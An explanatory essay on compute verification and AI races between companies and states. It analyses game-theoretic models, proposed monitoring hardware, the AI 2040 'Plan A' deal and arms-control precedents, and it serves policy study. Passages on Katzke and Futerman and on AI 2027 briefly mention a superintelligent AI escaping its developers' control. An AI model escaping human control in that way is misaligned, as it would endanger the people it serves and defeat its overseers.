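# Whether verifiable claims about compute use could ease AI races

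## Compute, AI races and the games used to describe them

Several companies, and the governments behind them, are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence. Many people who study the risks of AI worry that this competition pushes developers to move faster than they themselves think wise. A company that would like to slow down and test more cannot tell whether its rivals would do the same, so it keeps going. One proposed remedy is to let each side check how the other uses its chips. Advanced AI needs very large numbers of specialised chips, so these checks might allow rivals to rely on each other's promises to hold back. The argument over this proposal is partly about engineering and partly about what the rivals want, and it uses a few specific terms and two very simple games.

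### Compute

"Compute" is short for computing power, the capacity to do the arithmetic that AI runs on. People measure it in chips, chip-hours or total operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second will perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

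Compute is used for training and inference. Training builds or improves a model by repeatedly running data through a neural network and adjusting the network's numerical weights until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer or a piece of work. A training run needs far more compute than any one inference, which may occupy only a few dozen chips. Yet Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference takes most of the total, because so many people use the models at once. They cite an older estimate by Amazon's cloud business that put inference at 90% of its workload. The same chips can often do either job, so an outside observer who sees that a data centre is busy can't tell from that alone which one it is doing.

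AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. The last three are hard to police. Data and algorithms spread easily once someone has published or stolen them, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how a state may track it. Chips are easier to police because they are physical objects. A large cluster draws tens of megawatts, fills a building the size of several football fields and needs extensive cooling equipment. Only one party can use a chip at a time, and whoever holds it can cut off a user's access. Sastry and colleagues add that chips have measurable specifications, so an inspector can calculate computing capacity from the number of chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, relies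 on much the same list of properties but puts first the need for compute in frontier AI, citing a decade in which the compute used to train frontier models roughly doubled every six months.

The supply chain is also narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, say that tracking new chips is feasible only because so few companies make them. Chips are easy to count as they leave the factory but a good deal harder to count afterwards, though outsiders can already trace most of them to an owner. The paper reports that the research group Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million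 of them to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the remainder to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. It had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, but it was looking only for the largest sites.

Even a perfect count of compute would measure danger only indirectly. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rules would ideally ban dangerous development itself, but nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to write such a ban, so large training runs serve as a stand-in.

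### Races and the harm people fear from them

Economists call a competition to develop a technology a race when the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied the idea to AI companies. They were concerned about risks to people outside a company, which the company has too little incentive to take into account. They did not object to competition in general, and noted that a price war is bad for the firms in it but good for their customers. If one developer speeds up by spending less on safety testing, security and the study of social effects, its expected position in the race improves and its rivals' positions worsen, which gives them a reason to make the same cuts. The companies then end up in roughly the same positions as before but with riskier systems, and at the extreme, winning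 is barely worthwhile.

All this assumes that being first is an advantage. It may not be, because a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and customers, so Askell and colleagues present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. Companies that want to stay ahead of one another indefinitely, with no final goal to reach first, face the same temptation if the gaps between them are small. Drug companies also gain a great deal from speed, and the most plausible reason they do not race to the bottom on safety is that regulators, courts and buyers penalize them for failures. AI companies faced little of this pressure in 2019.

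Races between states have higher stakes and no regulator. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe that a government may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust others to do the same, since unilateral restraint could put it at a strategic disadvantage. They list signs that standards are already slipping: companies fell short of their commitments to fund safety work, products were rushed out, and legislators in both the United States and China backed away from stricter rules as each country tried not to fall behind the other. These examples come mostly from press reports from 2023 and 2024. They fit the theory, because standards slipped while competition was fierce, but companies also lower their standards for reasons unrelated to competition.

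### Verifiable claims

When a developer announces that it is being careful, a competitor has no particular reason to believe it. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers instead make verifiable claims, meaning statements that are precise enough to be false and can be tested against evidence, even if the evidence is not conclusive. For rivals, it is useful to define a verifiable claim slightly more narrowly, as a statement about one's own conduct that a distrustful outsider can check against evidence. The party making the claim is the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier. In an agreement between two rivals, each has both roles.

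Claims about compute differ enormously in how much they ask of the verifier.

The most modest kind of claim is that a developer trained a particular model with no more than a stated number of operations. Even this was not straightforward in 2020, because developers had no common standard for measuring compute, and an operation on 8-bit numbers demands much less of a chip than one on 64-bit numbers. Brundage and colleagues therefore asked at least one laboratory to account for one project's compute in great detail. They thought an auditor could also use such figures to compare the compute a company reported with the compute it had available, and ask about the difference.

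A more ambitious claim, such as "these chips run inference only," covers everything a set of machines does. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives this as an example of what the tools now in development should be able to prove. The verifier has to continuously distinguish one kind of work from another, and the prover will want to keep its models and its customers' data private.

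The broadest claim is that no training run above the limit took place anywhere. Inspecting known buildings cannot establish this. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three jobs: keep monitored chips from breaking the rules, make sure that newly made chips enter monitored sites, and find existing chips that someone has hidden. Baker and colleagues mainly distinguish declared compute, which the prover has reported, from undeclared compute. The difficulty also depends on how low the limit is. If a dangerous system needs fewer chips each year, smaller sites start to matter, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two jobs do.

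An agreement to hold back training would need something close to the worldwide claim, at least for the countries and companies that signed it.

### Two games

Game theory offers a spare way to describe the choice. Imagine two players, A and B, who each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, either to restrain (hold AI development to agreed limits) or to race (advance at full speed). Four letters stand for what a player gets:

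- C, if both restrain
- T, if it races while the other restrains
- R, if both race
- S, if it restrains while the other races

In the first game, the prisoner's dilemma, T = 4, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best reply is the choice with the best outcome for that player, given what the other does. If B restrains, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. Racing is therefore A's best reply in both cases, and because the table is symmetrical, it is also B's. An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither player gains by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium here is for both to race, which gives each player 1, although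 each would get 3 if both restrained.

The second game is the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, with C = 4, T = 3, R = 2 and S = 0.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B races, A still does better to race, getting 2 instead of 0. But if B restrains, A now does better to restrain, getting 4 instead of 3. The game therefore has two equilibria: both restrain or both race. Both players prefer the first, but they can still end up in the second because a player who restrains while the other races gets 0.

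Let p be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Askell and colleagues give the general condition that A should restrain if pC + (1 − p)S is greater than pT + (1 − p)R. With the numbers of the assurance game, this becomes 4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3. Two players who both sincerely want restraint will race if each is only 60% sure that the other will restrain. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint yields 3p and racing yields 3p + 1, so racing is better by one point however confident A is that B will restrain.

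The games differ in whether C or T is larger, that is, whether a player would still want to race if it knew for certain that its rival would not. The argument for verification depends on that comparison and on whether checking can change it. The particular numbers are only illustrative. The equilibria depend only on their order, but their sizes determine how much a player in the assurance game must trust its rival before it is willing not to race.

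### From the security dilemma to a field of research

The political scientist Robert Jervis compared these two games in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), long before anyone applied them to AI. He started from the fact that no authority above states can enforce their agreements. Without one, much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. This is called the security dilemma. For example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size threatened every country with a coast, whatever Britain intended.

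Jervis found officials whose reasoning closely resembled a payoff table. In a British army memorandum of 1903, the author considered building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build. If Britain alone built, it gained (T). If Russia alone built, Britain was much worse off (S). If both built, the advantages cancelled out and the money was gone (R). The author concluded that Britain should build. Jervis notes that the author never mentions the possibility that neither side would build (C).

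He also stated that inspection can ease the dilemma when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, as players in an assurance game are. The compute proposals rest on this idea. Inspection relieves immediate fears and gives warning of later threats, though even a perfect system cannot guarantee that the other side's intentions will stay the same. A state that can survive being cheated is in an easier position because it can wait to see what the other does before it reacts.

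Four decades later, Askell and colleagues listed nearly the same factors that favour cooperation, which in the letters used here are a higher C, a higher S, a lower T, a lower R and a higher p. They judged the stag hunt the easier problem because any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not vice versa.

Both works treat the single-shot game as a simplification, since rivals usually meet again. Jervis notes that in a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end, racing is no longer the only rational choice, because players can reward restraint and punish racing. Repetition may help less in AI than in other fields, because Askell and colleagues suggest that very fast progress would make the contest more like a game played once. They also concede that real restraint comes in degrees, and that a company may not be able to tell whether another is keeping to an agreement.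 Some scholars of international relations go further. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually poor models of conflict between states, and that models should focus on how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. This criticism applies to the tables above, which leave out inspections and penalties.

In their 2020 report on verifiable claims, Askell, Brundage, Hadfield and more than fifty others asked early on whether a developer can verify that its competitors will follow good practice instead of cutting corners. They proposed a set of tools, from outside audits to secure hardware, but said these would not be enough, because narrow claims are easier to check than the broad ones people care about, nobody may bother to check, and those who discover a false claim may lack the power to do anything about it.

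Much of the later work has focused on engineering. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) listed the verification of compute workloads among the field's unsolved problems. By 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten could compare eight detailed proposals for international agreements, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper at a leading machine-learning conference, described AI verification as a research agenda of its own. Amodo, a hardware firm with an interest in the matter because it builds tools for pacing AI development, reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support such tools. Pacing here means deliberately delaying the date at which automated AI development reaches a given level of capability. Amodo's own pilot taps the network traffic of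 a rack of Nvidia chips and reruns samples of the work to see whether the results match. A startup called Lucid Computing has submitted similar equipment to a government-funded team whose job is to defeat it.

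## The argument that checking turns a race into an assurance game

People who want rivals to open their compute to inspection usually reason that neither side will hold back unless it can see the other doing so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs, with verification central because the parties do not trust each other. Two separate arguments can lie behind this. The confidence argument is that both governments would rather hold back together than race while the other holds back, and lack only the assurance that the other will hold back too. The deterrence argument is that each would cheat if it could get away with it, and that inspection prevents this by exposing cheaters, who then lose what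 they hoped to gain.

Politicians' remarks rarely settle whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause frontier AI if its risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, take this as an example of the "assurance dilemma", the difficulty of knowing that an adversary will keep its word. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would give the same answer, since in both games the best reply to racing is to race. A more revealing question would be what the United States would do if it were certain that China had paused.

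### The confidence argument

Two players in an assurance game need no new incentives, only enough belief in each other. The condition for restraint given by Askell and colleagues yields an exact threshold. Player A is indifferent between restraining and racing when

pC + (1 − p)S = pT + (1 − p)R

Collecting terms gives p(C − T) = (1 − p)(R − S), so A switches from racing to restraint at

p* = (R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S))

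Here R − S is what A loses by restraining if B races, and C − T is what A loses by racing if B restrains. In the earlier assurance game these losses are 2 and 1, so restraining makes sense for A only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will restrain.

Inspection raises p without changing the payoffs, and even an imperfect inspection can make a difference. Suppose A and B are each 60% sure that the other will restrain, and therefore race. Suppose also that an inspection never accuses a player who is restraining and catches a racing player half the time. In 100 such cases, B restrains in 60 and passes all 60 inspections. B races in the other 40 and passes 20. A clean report therefore makes A 75% sure that B is restraining (60 cases out of 80), which is above the two-thirds threshold. If the inspection caught only one racing player in four, a clean report would bring A exactly to the threshold.

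### Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma

The hard part of the argument is showing that the rivals are in an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that they are, at least when states race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. They call the game a trust dilemma. They take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race and argue that these assumptions count against racing.

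The first assumption is that superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to improve suddenly, since gradual improvement would give other states time to catch up or intervene. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second assumption is that states understand all this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, and they address their conclusion to people who already hold both.

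They think three dangers follow, and the first is war. A nuclear-armed state that sees its deterrent about to become worthless has reason to attack the rival's data centres or chip factories before the work is finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. It might instead steal the results, and the leader would lose its lead. The leader could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. It could try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman think that is nearly impossible at the necessary scale. Or the rival might hold off because it still expected to win, but that would mean a very close race with no time to spare for safety.

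They also expect a race to make loss of control more likely, though they don't say how likely. An AI that could overwhelm every existing military would probably have improved extremely quickly, perhaps by automating AI research, leaving little time to develop ways to control it. If control failed, the state that built it would be in as much danger as its enemies. The last danger is that whoever commanded such a system would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, so a US victory could end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

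These dangers have to bring T below C, and some do so better than others. A pre-emptive attack threatens a state that races alone just as much as one that races against a competitor. The risk of losing control lowers T somewhat less, because a state with no competitor could slow down near the end. Concentration of power lowers T only for leaders who would regret holding that power.

If the argument succeeds, imperfect verification is enough. Katzke and Futerman point out that the critical level of trust, p*, is always below certainty, and say that it falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing, C − R, widens. The second claim is nearly right, but C − R does not itself appear in the formula for p*. The threshold falls if mutual racing becomes so bad that R drops towards S, or if C rises while T, the value of winning alone, stays the same, but not if T rises as fast as C.

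The trust needed depends heavily on the payoffs. The table in *The Manhattan Trap* gives 10 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. As printed, it also gives 2 to a state that cooperates with a defector, so there would be no dilemma because cooperation would be best whatever the other state did. Two entries were evidently swapped. The corrected values are C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, which make p* only 1/9.

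A different example in the same paper leads to a much higher threshold. In it, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It goes ahead because 90% is better than 80%. Counting survival as 1 and disaster as 0, C = 1, T and R are both 0.9, and S = 0. This makes p* 0.9, so the United States would need to be 90% sure that China would hold back too. The difference comes mostly from R. A state that expects to win whatever its rival does gives up a lot by waiting, so a leader close to building superintelligence needs far better verification than one in an even race.

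Katzke and Futerman expect verification to matter most at the start, when states need to establish trust, which then grows as each sees the other comply. They see little need for strong enforcement and consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology. They limit the claim to superintelligence projects and think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

### The deterrence argument

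Katzke and Futerman write that verification, unlike a binding commitment, does not change the payoffs. They add that neither state has reason to defect, because the other would see it and defect too. This is a deterrence argument, and it applies only to a state that would like to cheat. In an assurance game, a state that trusts its rival to cooperate does not want to defect, whether or not anyone is watching.

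So suppose the game is a prisoner's dilemma, with the earlier payoffs T = 4, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0. One party attempts a breakout, a secret advance while the other keeps to the agreement. The verifier catches it with probability q, and the other party then starts racing too, early enough that both end up with R. The cheater can expect (1 − q)T + qR. Restraint is a best reply to restraint if C is at least as large, which requires q to be at least

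q* = (T − C) / (T − R)

The numerator is what a successful breakout gains over mutual restraint. The denominator is how much getting caught lowers the cheater's payoff. With these payoffs, q* is 1/3.

At q = 1/2, the restrained side finds out half the time that its rival is racing, and joins the race. This lowers the payoff from racing against a restrained rival from 4 to 2.5 and raises the payoff from restraining against a racer from 0 to 0.5.

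| Prisoner's dilemma with q = 1/2 | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

This is now an assurance game. With the new numbers, p* is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 1/2. Better detection takes away the cheater's gain and also protects the party that trusted the cheater, so the necessary confidence falls quickly.

| Chance of catching a breakout (q) | Racing against a restrained rival | Restraining against a racer | Confidence needed (p*) |
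|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | none is enough |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1/6 |
| 9/10 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1/18 |

In every row, racing is still the best reply to racing. The same is true in the confidence argument, where the payoffs never changed. Inspection can therefore keep a truce going, but a good inspection system alone gives two states no reason to stop racing if each expects the other to continue. For the race to end, both have to start restraining themselves at about the same time, or one has to go first.

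The deterrence argument also depends on what B does after catching A cheating. If B keeps restraining, A gets 4 whether or not B knows, and even perfect detection leaves the prisoner's dilemma unchanged. B's threat to respond is believable to the extent that B prefers R to S once it knows A is racing. But B must also still have the means to race, and A's head start must not already be decisive. If a caught cheater kept enough of its lead to get 2 instead of 1, q* would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. If it got 3, only certain detection would be enough.

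Verification can also make mutual restraint more valuable. In the 2026 survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, notes that the tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. With working tools, the data centres could run again on permitted tasks, which would raise C, the payoff from mutual restraint. If mutual restraint meant shutting data centres down and C was only 2, the prisoner's dilemma above would need q of at least 2/3 instead of 1/3.

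### A model with a race at the end of it

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, replace these arbitrary payoffs with quantities that people can at least argue about. Two powers have an agreement. If one secretly breaks it, the other eventually finds out and also abandons it, and a race follows. Mutual cooperation is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let V be the value of winning, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both, and w the chance that the first to defect wins if it does not. Defection does not pay as long as

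V × (1 − d) × w < 1

The cheater's chance of winning, w, depends on how quickly the other side detects the cheating. It is close to 0.5 if detection is almost immediate, and it rises the longer the cheater works undisturbed. Aarne and Petrie choose V = 1.5 and d = 0.1, which makes the agreement stable if w is below 0.74. They think a good verification system could plausibly keep w below that level.

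They base d partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They reason that the risk would be higher without coordination. A high enough risk can make defection pointless however large the head start. By their inequality, this happens once d exceeds 1 − 1/V, or one third when V is 1.5. (They print this limit as 1/V, which does not follow from the inequality.)

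The choice of V matters more. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state which valued territory and resources in direct proportion to their amount would have a V between 2 and 10. At V = 2, with d still at 0.1, w must stay below 0.56. When V exceeds about 2.2, even instant detection fails, because the state values an even chance of winning an open race more than the agreement, so the threat of a race cannot deter it.

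If both sides are equally likely to win when both race, the model also gives how confident each must be that the other will restrain itself before it does the same. With V = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the required confidence is about 42% when w is 0.6 and about 83% when w is 0.7. In both cases neither side would want to break an agreement it trusted, but at w = 0.7 few governments would trust a rival enough to start.

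### Hardware that blocks as well as reports

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are a proposed way to provide this assurance. A secure processor beside each AI chip would report on the chip's work and could block computations that broke agreed rules. Ammann, who helped develop the proposal, and Hastings-Woodhouse want prevention as well as detection because a penalty may come too late if a violation causes a catastrophe. The parties would have to approve rule changes jointly, so no single government could rewrite the rules.

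Aarne and Petrie find that blocking breakouts in hardware could make an agreement less stable than relying on verification alone, even though a blocked breakout needs no response. With verification alone, the injured party still has unrestricted chips and can respond quickly, which keeps w near 0.5. But all those chips are also available for a sudden and very dangerous race if the agreement breaks down. When the hardware enforces the rules, ordinary cheating fails, but a state that secretly found a way around them would be racing against a rival whose chips were still restricted, which raises w. This is a particular risk if a software flaw lets one side free many chips at once.

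### Plan A

The most detailed proposal built on these arguments is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The group is known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is a recommendation written as a year-by-year story, and only the consequences it describes are meant as predictions. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called Plan A the least bad plan they knew of when they announced *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

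In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the project, the deal begins with the two governments taking joint control of the supply of new chips. They also trace almost all existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries meanwhile declare their compute and the whole world pauses new training runs, probably by limiting the declared chips to inference. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency". Frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but they keep the weights private because a covert project could use published weights to catch up and anyone could remove the models' safeguards.

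Both countries then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. They keep training more capable systems until the mid-2030s, when they stop at about the level of the most gifted people and have those AIs work on making more powerful ones safe. Each government regulates its own companies, without a world regulator, and the other governments can check what it is doing.

Plan A's designers do not expect the deal to last forever, so the plan does not simply freeze AI. *Introducing Plan A* cites the US–Russian START treaties, which held for decades and then lapsed in 2026. A small share of chips would stay hidden and might eventually produce something dangerous, and better chips and algorithms would in time let much smaller facilities do dangerous training. The deal therefore has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

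Sympathetic accounts of the plan use both arguments. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* makes the confidence argument, describing an arms control deal under which both countries can take the time they need without worrying that the other will race ahead. *Introducing Plan A* makes the more demanding deterrence argument that the deal must be "trustless", meaning good for each side even if the other is trying as hard as it can to cheat. This requires the designers to specify a response to cheating.

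Their response is "mutually assured compute destruction". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, chips built after the deal would have kill switches controlled by the rival, be located in third countries where they could be destroyed without starting a world war, or both. In the scenario, China builds data centres in Canada and the United States builds them in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips before they arrived. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. A government that broke the deal would lose much of the compute it had hoped to race with.

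Without that destruction, a failed agreement under the plan could be worse than none. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that the plan allows an enormous build-up of chips, which the rules keep away from the most dangerous research but which would all become available at once if the rules failed. This matters little to someone who thinks the present race will almost certainly end in extinction. But if the present risk is nearer 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have kept progress slow, the build-up could cause the explosion that the deal was meant to prevent. In the simple game, a larger stock of chips lowers R. That reduces q*, because a caught cheater has more to lose, but it also makes every breakdown more dangerous. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, accepts that limiting compute more and algorithms less might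 deal with the problem and would be easier to enforce.

Deterrence also requires governments to agree on what counts as cheating. Plan A lets governments see each other's research and then discuss whether to ban anything that worries them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal has no procedure for making such decisions. If the two governments could not agree on whether a new training method was forbidden, they would both know from perfect monitoring that it was in use, but neither would know whether a response was warranted.

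The two countries also start from unequal positions. In the scenario, China agrees partly because it shares the fear of losing control and partly because it is behind and prefers an enforced tie to the likely result of a race. The United States is ahead and has more to give up, and the designers assume that it chooses wisely. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the designers individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and put the chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%.

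Larsen also lists a variant in which the United States first regulates its own companies tightly enough to require a long slowdown, and seeks an international deal only if other countries do not follow. This could work in an assurance game, where a rival does best to slow down too if it can see the restraint and expects it to last. Verification would then let one country lead others out of the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would keep racing and benefit from the American slowdown.

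## The argument that checking records incentives without changing them

Skeptics of verification mostly accept that governments could learn a lot about each other's compute, but they question whether this knowledge would change what governments want or how they react. For example, a rival that wanted to exploit an American slowdown might do so in full view of American inspectors if it expected no consequences.

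### A perfect view of the other side

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, favours monitoring but acknowledges this limit.

The limit is clear if one player in each of the earlier games gets perfect information. Suppose A chooses first, B sees exactly what A has done before choosing, and neither can change its choice later.

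| | If A restrains | If A races | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | B races (4 instead of 3), and A gets 0 | B races (1 instead of 0), and A gets 1 | Races |
| **Assurance game** | B restrains (4 instead of 3), and A gets 4 | B races (2 instead of 0), and A gets 2 | Restrains |

Perfect information ends the race in the assurance game but has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where B will take advantage of A's restraint even if A can prove it beyond doubt.

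The prisoner's dilemma has a different outcome if B can bind itself in advance to copy whatever A does. A then gets 3 if it restrains and 1 if it races, so it restrains. Verification is necessary because B has to see A's choice in order to copy it, but A restrains because of B's commitment. B would rather race once A has restrained, so something also has to hold B to that commitment, usually A's ability to start racing later. So if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, Daley's remark defeats the confidence argument, which relies on knowledge alone, but not the deterrence argument, which already included a response.

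Read literally, though, the remark describes something worse than a prisoner's dilemma. Players in a prisoner's dilemma have a mutual interest in restraint, since both prefer the 3 they get from mutual restraint to the 1 they get from an open race. A leader that expects to win an open race might instead have payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, C = 2 and S = 0, a case game theorists call deadlock. Even if its rival catches it every time it cheats, the leader gets 3, which is better than the 2 it gets by complying. Both arguments then fail. Aarne and Petrie's model gives the same result for deterrence when a state values winning highly enough. Daley accepts that a state which expected a large lead to bring a lasting and decisive advantage would have no reason to join even a monitoring scheme, though the trailing state might be glad to.

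### After detection

The deterrence argument works only if a government acts on what its inspectors find. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it also fears consequences that outweigh its gains. Those consequences might be the disapproval of world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or measures that go further. He returned to the argument in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, during the debate over a ban on nuclear tests. Iklé did not oppose arms control, and later ran the US government's arms control agency.

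*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out several reasons Iklé expected a weak reaction to a detected violation. The injured government may value its long-term policies more than reversing an evasion that has already succeeded. People around the world soon forget a violation. The public will support penalties only if the evidence looks authoritative and impartial, and some people will oppose any military response because it makes war more likely. International organisations can help keep up the pressure, but a violator can exploit their weaknesses. Economic and political sanctions work best against cautious governments, which are not the ones most likely to cheat.

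Iklé also thought that restoring the old military balance would be a poor deterrent, because the cheater gains if nobody notices and is no worse off than before the treaty if somebody does. He called this "heads you lose, tails we're even". His argument holds for a state that never valued the agreement. If C equals R, the cheater loses nothing by being caught, and the necessary chance of detection, (T − C) / (T − R), is 1. If C is below R, as in deadlock, the formula gives more than 1, which no inspection can achieve. A state with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma has more to lose, so restoration alone will deter it once the chance of detection reaches the earlier threshold of one in three.

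Iklé had more faith in punishment that went beyond restoration, such as a military build-up that left the violator worse off than before the treaty. But the injured country would have to pay for the build-up and accept more dangerous competition, which he called a "double sacrifice". A harsher threat deters more if the violator believes it, but the violator is less likely to believe it.

Good detection may not deter cheating if the injured government hesitates to respond. Let r be the chance that it acts on a proven violation, and suppose a cheater who meets no response keeps the full benefit of racing alone. The chance that a breakout is found and answered is q × r, which must reach 1/3 in the prisoner's dilemma. A government that acts on half the violations it can prove needs to detect two-thirds of all violations. If it acts on fewer than a third, even certain detection is not enough.

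Roberts tested Iklé's pessimism against the events of the 1990s. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons, and strongly supported it for several years. Then some of the permanent members began to put the oil trade ahead of disarmament, and some suspected that the United States would keep sanctions in place until Saddam Hussein fell, whatever the inspectors reported. The Council was divided by 1998, before anyone knew whether Iraq still had the weapons. Roberts treated Iraq as a plain case of unpunished cheating, but after the 2003 invasion American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks in the early 1990s. North Korea is a clearer example because nobody disputed that it had broken its commitments, yet China ruled out sanctions, and neither China nor Russia would support a war.

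Governments sometimes prefer not to reveal what they know. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, an article in *International Organization*, uses declassified American documents to show that US leaders deliberately obscured violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime.

Some of this would matter less in a deal between the United States and China. Roberts found that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian governments took little in Iraq's, because they didn't feel threatened. A superpower whose main rival was secretly building more capable AI would feel threatened. But restoration may be impossible with AI. Daley notes that inspectors have provided "information, not a warning" if they find a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model.

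### What a good record of compliance would prove

Defenders of verification can reply that Iklé worried too much, because states keep most of the treaties they sign with very little punishment. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that most violations come from vague wording, weak administration or social and economic change, and that consultation and practical help work better than penalties. They also held that a high chance of discovery deters deliberate cheating whether or not sanctions follow.

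Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that the compliance record is good but not the conclusion drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts and finds that the local orchestras, whose rehearsals were cut by 75%, play as accurately as those of a rival district. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

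States also choose their treaties. Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States gain little by cheating on a shallow agreement, so they will keep it with or without enforcement. Downs and colleagues cite SALT II, the 1979 agreement on strategic weapons. It required both superpowers to remove some launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, which closely matched both sides' plans.

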